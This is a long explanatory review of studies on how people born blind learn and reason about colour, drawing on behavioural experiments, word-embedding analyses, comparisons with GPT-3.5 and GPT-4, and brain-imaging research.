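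The researchers put most weight on the odd-one-out task for shape. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65% of sighted participants picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and long legs. Among blind participants, 63% picked the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. This suggests that they relied on the kind of animal, but it is not clearly a mistake. A parrot and an ostrich are also similar in shape, since both have two legs, two wings and a beak, and the answer counted as correct was the one that most people in the online sighted group chose. With a wolf, a gorilla and a bear, most sighted people picked the wolf and most blind people picked the gorilla, and either answer can be defended.

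Inference works well for shape and texture because close relatives tend to be alike in both. The researchers compared each group's piles with a database of how closely the animals are related. For shape and texture, both groups' piles matched the database to a similar degree, but sighted people's colour piles did not match it (.03). Polar bears, sheep and swans are all white but are not closely related, while lions and panthers are both big cats but lions are yellow and panthers are black. Habitat is not much better as a guide to colour. Someone might guess from it that an animal living on snow is white, but not that a swan is.

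The blind group's colour piles matched the animals' relatedness slightly (.21). Some blind people may believe that related animals tend to have similar colours, or participants who knew the colours of only a few of the 30 animals may have sorted the rest by kind for lack of a better option. The match was much weaker than for shape and texture. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that blind people, like sighted people, know that colour is a poor guide to kind.

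Working out an animal's features from its kind still depends on description, but of a more general sort. To work out that an ostrich has feathers, a blind person has to know that ostriches are birds and that birds have feathers, and she probably learned both from what people said. The fact that birds have feathers covers thousands of species, but no similar fact covers their colours, so she learns that crows are black and swans are white only if somebody mentions each one. Manufactured things offer more to reason from, because people choose their colours for a purpose. Hauptman and colleagues found, for example, that blind adults expected a book of fairy tales to have more colours than an instruction manual.

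## How people born blind explain and predict the colours of objects

In a 2021 study, Kim and colleagues asked 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults for a common colour of bananas. Only half of the blind adults said yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted adults (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). But both groups expected two bananas to have the same colour and two cars to have different ones, and they gave similar explanations for why things have the colours they do.

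The researchers had expected something like this, proposing in an early abstract, *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color*, that blind people are more likely to learn causal facts about colour than simple pairings such as banana and yellow.

### Three types of object

The researchers chose natural kinds, such as lemons, and two types of artefacts (things that people make). The first type has a colour that serves a function, such as a stop sign, which is red partly so that drivers notice and recognise it. The second type, such as a car, has a colour with no such function, so it comes in whatever colours buyers like. To check this division, the researchers asked 20 people online to rate from 1 to 7 how important each artefact's colour is to its function, and counted a colour as functional if its average rating was above 4.

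Anyone who understands why objects have the colours they do should expect two lemons to be the same colour because lemons grow in much the same way, and two stop signs to be the same colour because drivers need to recognise them. They should not expect two cars to be the same colour.

### Naming the colours

Blind and sighted participants named the colours of 54 objects. The researchers measured agreement within each group with Simpson's diversity index, as in the animal study. The blind participants agreed with one another much less than the sighted did. According to Barratt, both groups agreed more about natural objects and artefacts with functional colours than about artefacts whose colour has no function. But the gap between the groups was about as large for artefacts with functional colours as for the other two types. This makes sense, because knowing that stop signs need a fixed colour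 doesn't tell anyone that the colour is red.

The banana result is hard to reconcile with the study by Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately. The samples were small, and Connolly's participants may have known more. The wording of the question may also have mattered. For 30 of the objects, Kim and colleagues asked for "one common color", and green is a defensible answer for bananas. But nearly all sighted people answered yellow to the same question, so the wording can't explain the whole difference.

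### Predicting whether two objects will match

For each object, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely two examples picked at random were to have the same colour. As a control, they also rated how likely two people picked at random were to do the same thing with the object. People do many different things with a leaf but mostly drive a car, so the ratings for use should reverse the pattern for colour. Both groups showed this reversal, so they were evidently not just giving high numbers to natural things.

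Sighted people could answer the colour question by remembering lemons and cars they have seen. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues invented objects that nobody has seen. They asked participants to imagine discovering an unknown civilisation on a remote island. The islanders used green gems called "Enly" for power and yellow devices called "Kanpa" to spray odourless chemicals in their homes. Participants heard the colour of one example of an object and rated how likely the next one was to have the same colour.

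The table shows the middle rating that the researchers' statistical model implies for an average participant and an average object of each type.

| | Real objects, sighted | Real objects, blind | Invented objects, sighted | Invented objects, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural kinds | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Artefacts whose colour has a function | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Artefacts whose colour has no function | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

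The early abstract called the two groups' inferences "identical", which is slightly too strong. Blind participants were less sure than sighted ones that two real natural objects of the same kind would be the same colour, and the difference was statistically significant. Someone who isn't certain what colour lemons are has reason to be more cautious about whether the next two will match than someone who has seen hundreds of yellow ones. The difference disappeared with the invented objects, which sighted people had no memories of.

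Dividing colours into functional and non-functional is crude, since colour can matter more or less to what an object does. So the researchers also compared participants' ratings with the online ratings of how much each artefact's colour matters. For the 20 real artefacts, the correlation was 0.55 for sighted participants and 0.60 for blind participants. For the invented artefacts, it was 0.73 for sighted participants and 0.57 for blind participants, but these correlations are based on only nine objects, and the blind group's was not statistically significant.

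### Explaining the colours

In the last experiment, participants named the most common colour of each of 24 objects and said whether all objects of that kind had it. They then explained, in 1 to 165 words, why the objects were that colour. Four coders, who did not know which group an answer came from, sorted the explanations into nine types. The researchers generally kept a label only if at least three coders agreed on it.

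When explaining the colours of natural objects, about a third of both blind and sighted participants said that the object just is that way, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For artefacts with functional colours, about half of each group appealed to convention and about a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see. The groups differed most on artefacts whose colour has no function. Barratt reports that 64% of one group and 44% of the other mentioned aesthetic choices, and the higher figure appears to be for the sighted group.

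The explanations are weaker evidence than the predictions. "It just is that way" shows no understanding in either group, and the types of explanation are so broad that a good one and a poor one can count as the same type. But the answers show that people can reason sensibly about a colour they have got wrong. According to Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way as* (2021), one explanation was that polar bears are black to absorb heat. Polar bears look white, but the explanation uses a true fact, that dark surfaces absorb more heat from sunlight.

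Judy Kim, the study's first author, wrote in a thread reposted by New Savanna (2021) that "the 'why' is acquired even when the 'what' is not". One plausible reason is that a single explanation, like the fact that birds have feathers, covers many cases, whereas people have to learn the colours of things one by one. Explanations may also be easier to remember because they connect with other things people know.

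Kim said that language is part of how blind people learn these explanations, but otherwise left the question open. The researchers' guess, quoted by Medical Xpress, is "casual learning through conversation and reading". They did not test children, so they could not say whether blind children learn these things later than sighted children, who can start learning about colour before they can talk.

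### Why blueberries are called blue

People call blueberries blue, even though the flesh inside is pale. In *Why blueberries are blue* (2020), Kim and Bedny asked how people decide which of an object's colours to name it by. They suspected that people consider how others normally view the object and what its colour is for, rather than using whichever colour they see most often.

Twenty people born blind and 15 sighted people heard about invented objects that had one colour inside and another outside, or one colour by day and another at night. They chose which colour to call each object. Both groups usually chose the outside colour and the daytime colour. When the object was meant for use at night, both groups switched to the night colour. A road marker that is grey by day and glows green after dark would be such an object.

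This bears on the formula that a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. The blind participants had a workable idea of what normal conditions are and adjusted it when an object's purpose called for different ones. Because Kim and Bedny described both colours to them, the participants needed to know that people use colour words with a viewer in mind, but not what any real object looks like.

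Part of this knowledge may not be specific to colour. People also touch the outside of an object first, and a blind person might call a peach fuzzy for the same reason that a sighted person calls a blueberry blue. Kim and Bedny included textures in the experiment for comparison. Knowledge about day and night is harder to explain this way, because light doesn't change how an object feels.

### Guessing how many colours an object has

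In 2025, Hauptman and colleagues asked participants to guess how many colours one object has, a more precise question than whether two objects match. The answer depends on the maker's purpose. Makers of fruit sweets use several colours because each stands for a flavour, but makers of painkillers have no need to do this.

The researchers wrote descriptions of 60 artefacts in 30 pairs. The two objects in each pair had the same general shape, but having many colours would help only one of them do its job. For example, they paired fruit sweets with mild painkillers, and a fairy tale book with an instruction manual. Nineteen adults born blind took part at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind, and 59 sighted adults of similar age and education took part online. The researchers split the sighted adults into a group of 19, to match the size of the blind group, and a reference group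 of 40, against which they scored everyone else. They also put the same questions to a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, which they describe as trained only on text.

Blind and sighted participants both guessed more colours for artefacts that benefit from having many, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between the groups. Their guesses also correlated strongly with 20 other sighted people's ratings of how helpful many colours would be to each object (0.84 for the sighted group and 0.82 for the blind group). Hauptman and colleagues take this as support for the idea that blind people infer the number of colours from an object's purpose. However, the raters could see, so they may have called colours helpful to fruit sweets partly because they had seen how colourful fruit sweets are. The ratings may therefore partly reflect appearance.

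The next table gives the correlations between people, and between people and GPT-4. For the first column, the researchers correlated each person's guesses with the reference group's average or with GPT-4's guesses, and averaged the results. For the second, they used group averages to correlate the differences in colour between the two members of each pair.

| | Number of colours | Difference within pairs |
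|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with the sighted reference group | .72 | .86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | .59 | .51 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | .50 | .60 |
| Sighted people with GPT-4 | .50 | .23 (not significant) |

Blind people's guesses agreed well with sighted people's, though sighted people agreed more closely with one another. The gap is wider in the second column. Anyone who knows what a fairy tale book is for can infer that it has more colours than a manual, but judging how many more is easier for someone who has looked through some of these books. Participants' explanations fit this. One sighted person said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful", whereas a blind person said that they are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention".

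### What the GPT-4 results show

GPT-4's guesses resembled human ones, so written text must contain a good deal of information about how colourful things are. This makes it more plausible that blind people learned what they know from language, but doesn't prove it, because they also learn what objects are for by handling and using them.

In the comparison of pairs, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (.60) but not reliably with sighted people (.23). This is weak evidence that blind people and GPT-4 think about colour in a similar way because both learned about it from words. Hauptman and colleagues did not report a test of whether .60 is reliably higher than .23. By a standard formula for comparing two such correlations, a gap this large among 30 pairs would come up by chance roughly 3% of the time, so the gap is probably real but the evidence is thin. When the researchers compared guesses about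 individual objects, GPT-4 was no closer to blind people than to sighted people, with a correlation of .50 for both.

Even a firm result would not show how blind people or GPT-4 arrived at their guesses, because the same answer can come from reasoning or from memory. Blind people may reason from a maker's purpose while GPT-4 draws on the many descriptions of colourful storybooks in its training text, or the reverse may be true. All 60 artefacts were of familiar kinds that people write about, so the experiment could not separate inference from memory in GPT-4. Invented artefacts with stated purposes, like the ones on the island, would be a better test.

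Hauptman and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. Blind people's differences within pairs matched sighted people's (.51) while GPT-4's did not, so blind people seem to have learned something that GPT-4 missed. GPT-4's guess for scrapbooking tape was also very unlike a human one. It was 4.75 standard deviations above GPT-4's own average, while sighted people's guess was slightly below theirs. But one strange guess among 60 is weak evidence of a different method, and the researchers leave open whether language models acquire anything like a causal understanding of colour.

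GPT-4's explanations don't settle the matter either. Its explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen", although GPT-4 has never seen a manual. People write this kind of sentence when they explain a guess, and GPT-4 learned to produce similar text, so the explanation may have little to do with how GPT-4 arrived at the number.

### Knowledge of colour or knowledge of kinds

A critic could accept all these results and still doubt that blind people understand colour. Members of a natural kind tend to be alike in most ways, while artefacts vary in features that don't affect their use. Someone who knows this could predict that two gems match in colour and two cars don't, without knowing anything specific to colour.

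To test this objection, suppose the researchers had replaced the word "colour" with a made-up word, "glim", and told participants only that every object has a glim. People could guess that two lemons have the same glim, but they could not say whether glim matters more for a stop sign than for a car, because that depends on what glim does. To answer the same question about colour, a person has to know that people can see colour from a distance and use it as a signal. The blind participants' answers about artefacts depended on how much colour matters to each one, so the participants knew more about colour than anyone could know about glim. Similarly, a storybook and a manual, one of Hauptman's pairs, are both books, so knowing how books in general vary does not tell a person which has more colours.

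Other results also count against the objection. The animal study suggested that blind people know that colour is a poorer guide than shape to what kind of animal something is. The sighted participants, too, must have relied on general knowledge when they judged the invented objects, yet nobody concludes that they don't understand colour.

The objection is partly right, because the island task measured what people know about colour in general, not about any particular colour. If the gems had been yellow and the spraying devices green, the sensible answers would have been much the same. A participant could get them all right without knowing whether green is closer to yellow or to red. Bedny and Kim's experiment asking blind adults to judge uses of "redder" is better evidence about knowledge of particular colours, because the answers depended on knowing that purple is closer to red than blue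 is.

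## How language teaches that red is hot and blue is cold

Most sighted people agree that red is hot and blue is cold. Some of these associations have an obvious source in things people see, such as glowing embers. But in a 2021 experiment by Saysani and colleagues, people born blind made much the same associations.

Twelve people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, all native speakers of English, rated nine colour words (red, orange, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, black and white) on 17 scales. Each scale had seven points between two opposites, such as cold and hot, unripe and ripe, or submissive and aggressive. The two groups' ratings were very similar overall, but the blind participants differed more from one another, as they did in Marmor's experiment. Only some of them rated the colours much as sighted people did. On one measure of agreement within a group, where 1 means that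 everybody gave identical ratings, the blind participants scored 0.35 and the sighted 0.49, so even the sighted participants often disagreed about how happy or stale a colour is.

### Measuring an association in text

Blind people presumably learn from language that blue is cold. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) used word embeddings to test whether written English contains enough information for this. Each word's embedding was a list of 300 numbers that a program learned by predicting the word's neighbours.

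A list of numbers can be pictured as an arrow. Subtracting the list for "cold" from the list for "hot" gives an arrow that points from cold towards hot. The researchers then measured how closely the arrow for a colour word points in the same direction:

score = cos(hot − cold, colour) = (hot − cold) · colour / (|hot − cold| × |colour|)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and the vertical bars mean the length of an arrow. The score is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

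Suppose each word had only two numbers, with invented values of (5, 2) for "hot", (1, 5) for "cold", (12, 5) for "red", (4, 3) for "yellow" and (5, 12) for "blue". Hot minus cold is (4, −3), an arrow of length 5. The arrow for "red" has length 13, so its score is (4 × 12 − 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 33/65, or about 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.28 for "yellow" and about −0.25 for "blue". In this example, red is the hottest of the three colours and blue is the coldest.

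The researchers calculated a score for each colour on each scale and tested how well the scores predicted people's ratings. When the embeddings came from a large collection of American fiction, a score one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.68 standard deviations higher among sighted participants and 0.46 higher among blind ones. *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, by van Paridon and Lupyan, reports a second analysis that added 130 sighted American students and found effects of 0.40 for the sighted and 0.33 for the blind. Both analyses used the same 12 blind participants, so the lower figure for them must come from differences in the analysis. The smaller effects are still substantial, and would amount to 0.8 and about 0.7 of a point on the seven-point scale if ratings had a standard deviation of two points.

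Van Paridon and colleagues tested whether a few obvious pairs, such as green and unripe, explained the whole effect. They used a database of the words people associate with a given word, in which 18% had answered "green" for "unripe". Controlling for the answers in the database reduced the effects only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.58 for sighted participants and from 0.46 to 0.37 for blind ones. The text therefore predicted ratings for less obvious pairs too.

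### Direct and indirect links between words

The fiction collection predicted people's ratings better than any other text, including a collection of web pages about ten times larger. Transcripts of speech did worst. Van Paridon and colleagues suggest that fiction contains more idioms in which people turn blue, green or red. They also note that the transcripts came mostly from news programmes and radio interviews, so the result is weak evidence of what a blind child could learn from conversation at home.

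A text can link "blue" with "cold" directly, by using both words in one sentence, as in "his lips were blue with cold". It can also link them indirectly, by using each near the same third word. For example, if some sentences mention green tomatoes and others mention unripe tomatoes, a program that predicts neighbouring words has to predict "tomatoes" from both "green" and "unripe". Training therefore makes the lists of numbers that represent "green" and "unripe" more similar, even if the two words never share a sentence.

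To see which kind of link mattered, the researchers removed sentences from the fiction and trained new embeddings on the rest. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales cut only 1% of the text and made no real difference to the predictions. They then asked 100 sighted students to name things that fit both a colour and an adjective, such as something red and fast. Removing every sentence that contained any of the 242 answers given by at least two students cut 31% of the text and sharply weakened the predictions.

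Having less text to learn from can't be the whole reason the program did worse. When the researchers removed sentences containing words close in meaning to those on the scales, they cut 80% of the text but did less damage than when they removed the students' words. Removing a random 31% would have been a better comparison, but neither paper includes one.

van Paridon and Lupyan also recorded how far each sentence moved "blue" along the line between hot and cold during training. All of the 1,000 most influential sentences contained "blue", "hot" or "cold", but only a few contained more than one of them. One of these sentences describes cold seaside air. It doesn't mention blue, but it puts "cold" near "seaside", a word that presumably also turns up near "blue". Words the students had suggested were especially common in the influential sentences. "Snow" links white with cold, for example, and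 "banana" links yellow with ripe.

These experiments show how a word-embedding program learns that blue is cold, but people may learn it differently. Van Paridon and colleagues point out that programs of this type make little use of two words appearing side by side, because they are trained to predict a word's surroundings. A person can learn the association from one sentence about somebody's lips being blue with cold. The removal experiment shows that the program can learn it without such sentences, but blind people may still rely on them.

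To see whether people learn these associations from text, Van Paridon and colleagues asked 100 sighted students how much they read and tested how many authors' names they recognised. Those who read more did not give ratings closer to the fiction embeddings. The students may have been too similar in background for reading to make a difference. Sighted people can also learn about colour in other ways, so the same test with blind people would be more informative.

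The text also predicted sighted people's ratings better than blind people's. This is a little surprising if blind people depend more on language. In *Embodied language of emotions*, a study of where in the body people feel different emotions, associations in Italian text fitted the answers of people born blind better (a correlation of 0.38) than those of sighted people (0.29). The result for colour may differ because sighted people wrote the novels and because the blind participants' ratings varied more, which makes them harder to predict from any source.

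### Heavy red and high-pitched yellow

People also match colours with qualities that no colour has, such as weight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, asked 46 blind and 46 sighted adults in Italy and Belgium which is heavier, red or yellow. The blind participants had all lost their sight before the age of three and had no visual memory of colour. The researchers paired each of them with a sighted person of the same sex and language and of similar age and education.

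Both groups chose red more often than expected by chance, but the preference was significantly weaker among blind participants. The published test statistics imply that 42 of the 46 sighted participants and 31 of the 46 blind participants chose red. Some of them must have guessed. If everyone without an opinion picked at random, about 83% of the sighted participants and 35% of the blind ones actually associated red with weight.

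The blind participants had no general difficulty with odd questions. When asked whether a boulder is sour or sweet, both groups tended to say sour, and the blind participants did so slightly more often. Barilari and colleagues conclude that language can establish the link between red and weight and that seeing colours strengthens it. Alternatively, people may seldom write or talk about how heavy colours are, so fewer blind people pick up the idea. Sight would then matter because it gives people another chance to learn the association.

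The transfer seems even less complete for musical pitch. Saysani reported in 2019 that blind people did not separate red from green when they matched colours with pitches. It is not clear that language offers them anything to learn here, since Spence and Di Stefano found little agreement among the many matches of notes and colours that people have proposed over the centuries. For instance, the composer Rimsky-Korsakov thought of F major as green, while Scriabin matched the note F with dark red.

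### The dispute over animal colours

In the study by Kim and colleagues, blind adults agreed much less with sighted adults about the colours of animals than about their shapes. Two short papers in 2019 disagreed about whether text can teach blind people that flamingos are pink, for example. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan found visual knowledge about animals in the statistics of text, which suggests that blind people could learn it from patterns in the words they hear and read. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, replied that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

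Van Paridon and Lupyan were on opposite sides of this exchange but later wrote the papers about hot and cold colours together. Their results suggest why animal colours may be harder to learn from text. Snow, ice, fire and blood appear in many sentences, and each connects a colour with several adjectives. To learn an animal's colour in the same indirect way, a program would have to detect that "flamingo" and "pig" both appear near words connected with pink. But stories about pigs mostly mention farms and mud, and those about flamingos mention lagoons, so little of the text around either word relates to colour.

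Both sides could be partly right. A statistical method can find a faint pattern in millions of sentences when a researcher knows which pattern to look for. A blind reader meets far fewer sentences and has no particular reason to look in them for the colour of flamingos. The 2019 exchange did not settle how much of the information in text a blind person could use.

### Colour metaphors in people and in GPT-3.5

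Colours are also associated with abstract things, as in "green with envy". In *Statistical or embodied?*, a 2025 study by Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, people with normal colour vision, people with colour-blindness and a language model chose colours for words that mostly have no established colour. The researchers wanted to know whether language alone is enough to understand such associations or people also need "embodied" experience, gained through the senses and body.

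According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men chose which of twelve colours best and worst matched each word. The words included emotions, academic subjects, the numbers one to five and made-up words such as "gricker". The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model trained on text, more than 100 times.

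For any given word, around 20% to 40% of the men in each group chose the same colour, compared with about 8% expected by chance. The two groups' choices were very similar. GPT-3.5 was consistent too, but its choices often differed from theirs. People most often matched "math" with blue, and so did GPT-3.5, even more strongly. People most often chose grey for "gricker", whereas GPT-3.5 chose green. Grey and green both start with "gr", as "gricker" does, so perhaps people and the model were both going by spelling, which requires no experience of colour.

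GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers asked for opposites. People's most common choice for the opposite of "math" was pink, and the model's was purple. The question has no correct answer, but purple is an odd choice because the model had matched "math" with blue, which is next to purple on the colour circle. The model also gave less coherent explanations of unfamiliar metaphors. McNulty (2025), in *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?*, reports that the model explained "it was a very pink party" sensibly, by connecting pink with happiness and kindness, but had more trouble with "the meeting made him burgundy".

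In an interview for AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argued that these results count against the idea that colour-blind people learn about colour only from the statistics of language, because their choices would then be closer to GPT-3.5's than other people's are. But colour-blind people were raised by other people, speak the language aloud and have emotions. Any of this could make them resemble other people more than they resemble GPT-3.5, even if their eyes contributed nothing. People of all kinds tend to match the made-up word "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one, and Guilbeault himself thinks colour-blind people can draw on such intuitions. These would reflect embodied experience of things other than colour, and blind people have plenty of that too.

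The researchers' own summary, the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, says the same similarity between colour-blind and other people suggests instead that seeing colour "isn't strictly necessary" for understanding language about it. Similarly, *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that people with and without colour-blindness associate much the same emotions with colours, whether they see the colours or only read their names.

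Neither study can show what happens without any colour vision, because most colour-blind people see some colours. People born blind provide better evidence. In the first experiment of *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind*, the researchers detected no difference between how well blind and sighted people understood visual metaphors. But the metaphors were familiar, and a person who has never seen light can learn a familiar metaphor as just another meaning of a word, such as "bright" meaning clever.

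The 2025 study also included painters, who interpreted unfamiliar colour metaphors better than the other groups and more often explained them by referring to experience. Nadler and colleagues take this as a sign that working with colour deepens a person's understanding of it. That may be right, but the study can't rule out that painters did better because they read and talk about colour more than most people, or because people who think hard about colour are more likely to take up painting.

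One language model also cannot show the limits of what text can teach. The researchers said language models may never fully approximate how humans think, partly because GPT-3.5 had already learned from most of the internet. But GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and models trained on similar text differ greatly in what they can do. GPT-3.5's answers about burgundy meetings may therefore tell us more about that model than about learning from words.

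### GPT-4 and the colours of concepts

*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 with people on exact shades instead of a dozen colour names. Around 700 American students had looked at coloured squares and used a slider to rate how strongly they associated 71 colours with concepts such as "carrot", "night" and "justice". The researchers asked GPT-4 for ratings of the same colours and 70 concepts, but gave it each colour as a hex code, a string of characters that sets how much red, green and blue light a screen shows. The code for pure red is #FF0000.

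For each concept, the researchers correlated GPT-4's ratings of the 71 colours with the students' average ratings. The correlations averaged 0.71, or 0.73 when the researchers averaged ten answers from the model. GPT-4 therefore matched the students well, but clearly less closely than one half of the students matched the other (0.93). It did worst on concepts that have no particular colour, such as "near", on which the students also agreed least. Once the researchers accounted for this, GPT-4 did no worse on abstract concepts than on concrete ones.

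The researchers also used GPT-4's ratings to choose colours for bar charts, and students matched the bars with the right concepts 81% of the time. Students in an earlier experiment scored 66% with colours chosen from human ratings, but they did the task online in spring 2020, when the pandemic may have made them less attentive.

These results don't show that ordinary language is enough. In one experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues treat GPT-4 given hex codes as a language-only model, but they also describe GPT-4 as multimodal, meaning it handles images as well as text. OpenAI has not published the details of its training. When the researchers gave a version that accepts images both the hex code and a coloured square, the average correlation rose to 0.80. The square alone was not reliably better than the code alone.

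The result was clearer for two small models with public weights. Qwen-3, which takes only text, averaged 0.39, while a version of the same size that also takes images averaged 0.50. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that learning such associations depends on combining language with vision. Images evidently helped, but this conclusion seems too strong, since the text-only Qwen-3 still matched people's ratings significantly on 35 of the 70 concepts.

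A model trained only on text can learn about colour from the code in web pages. This code sets the colours of text, backgrounds and drawings, and it sits in the same file as the words. A model that processes enough pages about the sea can learn which hex colour codes tend to appear alongside the word "ocean". Most blind people, like most sighted people, never read this code and learn that the ocean is blue by being told.

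## Where colour knowledge is held in blind and sighted brains

Two people can give the same answer to a question about colour but reach it in different ways. Brain scans offer some evidence about how they reached it, which the answers alone can't. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood supply that follow nerve cell activity, so it shows roughly which parts of the brain become more active when someone hears "red" or thinks about a banana.

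When sighted people recall an object's colour, they use parts of the brain that also respond when they see colours. The usual explanation, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection*, is that people learn an object's colour by seeing it and store the knowledge in high-level visual areas. People born blind can't have learned it that way, so their knowledge must have another basis. Sighted people might have it too, since they also hear and read about colours.

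### Hearing "red", "rain" and "freedom"

Researchers often study abstract ideas by comparing brain activity for words like "freedom" and "cup". These words differ in at least two ways, because nobody can perceive freedom with the senses or point to it. Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, separated the two differences by testing people born blind, who can't perceive a rainbow even though a sighted friend can point to it.

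Twelve adults born blind and 14 sighted adults of similar age and education listened to Mandarin words in a scanner. The words came in eight sets of ten. One set named everyday objects, such as "cup", and another named abstract ideas, such as "freedom". The other six sets formed three pairs.

| | Blind people can perceive it | Only sighted people can perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| Sky and weather | rain | rainbow |
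| Places | beach | island |
| Features of objects | square | red |

A blind person can feel sand and hear waves, but an island is too big for anyone to feel its whole shape. If a brain region responds to whether people can perceive a thing, it should respond differently to "rain" and "rainbow" in blind people but similarly in sighted people. The researchers matched each pair of word sets for familiarity, the age at which people learn the words, and other properties.

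Participants only had to respond when they heard the name of a fruit. In one session they heard words in blocks, each from a single set, and in another they heard the words one at a time. The researchers used the block session to find regions of interest and the other session to measure activity in them. Using separate data matters because when a region is picked for its large effect, that effect tends to look larger than it is if measured with the same data.

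The clearest differences were in the left anterior temporal lobe, the front end of the lobe that runs along the side of the head.

| Part of the left anterior temporal lobe | Blind group | Sighted group |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (dorsal) | More active for "red" and "rainbow" than for "square" and "rain" | No difference between these words |
| Outer (lateral) | More active for "freedom" than for "rainbow" | Same as the blind group |
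| Inner (medial) | More active for "cup" than for "freedom", and for "rain" than for "rainbow" | More active for "cup" than for "freedom" |

The upper part was also more active for "freedom" than for "cup" in both groups. So it seems to respond to words for things the listener knows about but can't perceive, which include freedom for both groups and also red for blind people.

Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red "the way you and I learn about quarks", or about justice or virtue. The scans fit the comparison with quarks better than the one with justice. In the blind group, the outer part was more active for words like "freedom" than for words like "red" and "rainbow", so red was not just another abstract idea to them. A quark, like a rainbow to a blind person, exists in the world but can't be perceived directly. Striem-Amit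 and colleagues expect the upper part to respond to quarks and black holes in sighted people too, but they didn't test this because such words are hard to match with others for frequency and the age at which people learn them.

They also scanned the participants at rest. Activity in the upper part rose and fell with activity in parts of the language network, while the inner part was more closely linked to areas that process information about objects from several senses. The links were largely the same in both groups. This is one reason to think the upper part deals with knowledge people get from language.

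The experiment provides limited evidence about colour knowledge, because participants could spot every fruit name without thinking about what red is like or which things are red. Using representational similarity analysis, the researchers also found that activity patterns in the upper part followed the blind participants' ratings of how perceptible each thing was to them. They did not use the analysis to test whether the pattern for "red" was closer to the pattern for "orange" than to the one for "green". The region may well hold such facts, but the evidence for that has to come from other experiments.

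The groups were also small. In the second session, the difference between the groups in the upper part would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. The inner part again tended to respond more strongly to "rain" than to "rainbow" in blind people in that session, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

### Looking for the colours of objects

In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) studied where the brain holds knowledge of object colours, such as the red of roses. They compared sighted people with people blind from birth or early life. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2018 study.

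To find colour knowledge in a scan, researchers need more than a region that becomes active, because a region could be active for many reasons. Liu and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, did it in their later study with representational similarity analysis:

1. Participants see grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judge whether each one's skin is normally red.
2. For each small sphere of brain tissue, a computer makes a table of how different the patterns of activity are for every pair of items.
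3. Participants separately rate how similar the items' colours are.
4. The researchers correlate the two tables, after removing the effects of shape, of the pictures' general appearance and of similarity in meaning.

If a sphere holds colour knowledge, a cherry and a tomato should produce more similar patterns in it than a cherry and a lime. The fourth step is needed because things of the same colour are often alike in other ways. Blind people can't see the pictures, but the same method works with spoken names.

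Wang and colleagues found that the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe carried knowledge of object colours in both blind and sighted people, while the visual cortex carried it only in sighted people. In *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, Lu, Wang and Bi (2023) identify the visual area as the posterior fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain towards the back. The blind and sighted groups' performance on the colour tasks was only "partially" similar, which fits the large differences found in other studies of blind people's knowledge of object colours.

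Bottini, Ferraro and colleagues (2020) found a similar split for the colours themselves. In *Brain Regions Involved in Conceptual Retrieval in Sighted and Blind People*, they played colour words to sighted people and people born blind. They relied on adaptation, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when it has just processed something similar. If a region's response to "orange" drops more after "red" than after "blue", the region must in some way register that orange is closer to red.

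In the sighted group, similar colours produced adaptation at the back of the brain, near an area that Ostarek and Bottini identify as part of V4, which processes seen colour. In the blind group, the adaptation was stronger in temporal regions. This differs slightly from the results of Wang and colleagues, who found a temporal region that both groups share, whereas Bottini and colleagues suggest that blind people rely on such regions more. Both could be right, because one study tested knowledge of which colours are alike and the other tested knowledge of which objects have which colours.

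Ostarek and Bottini think these results also bear on Locke's trumpet. If blind people understood colours by matching each one with a sound or texture of their own, thinking about colour should involve the areas that handle sounds and textures, but the scans pointed to language regions. The evidence isn't decisive, because the upper temporal lobe also contains the main areas for hearing.

### Two forms of knowledge

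Bi (2021), in *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain*, brings these findings together and proposes that the brain holds knowledge of the world in two forms. One form is derived from the senses and held in the areas that handle perception and movement. The other is derived from language and held in the upper anterior temporal lobe and the wider language network. On this account, sighted people hold the fact that bananas are yellow in both forms, while people born blind hold it only in the language-derived form.

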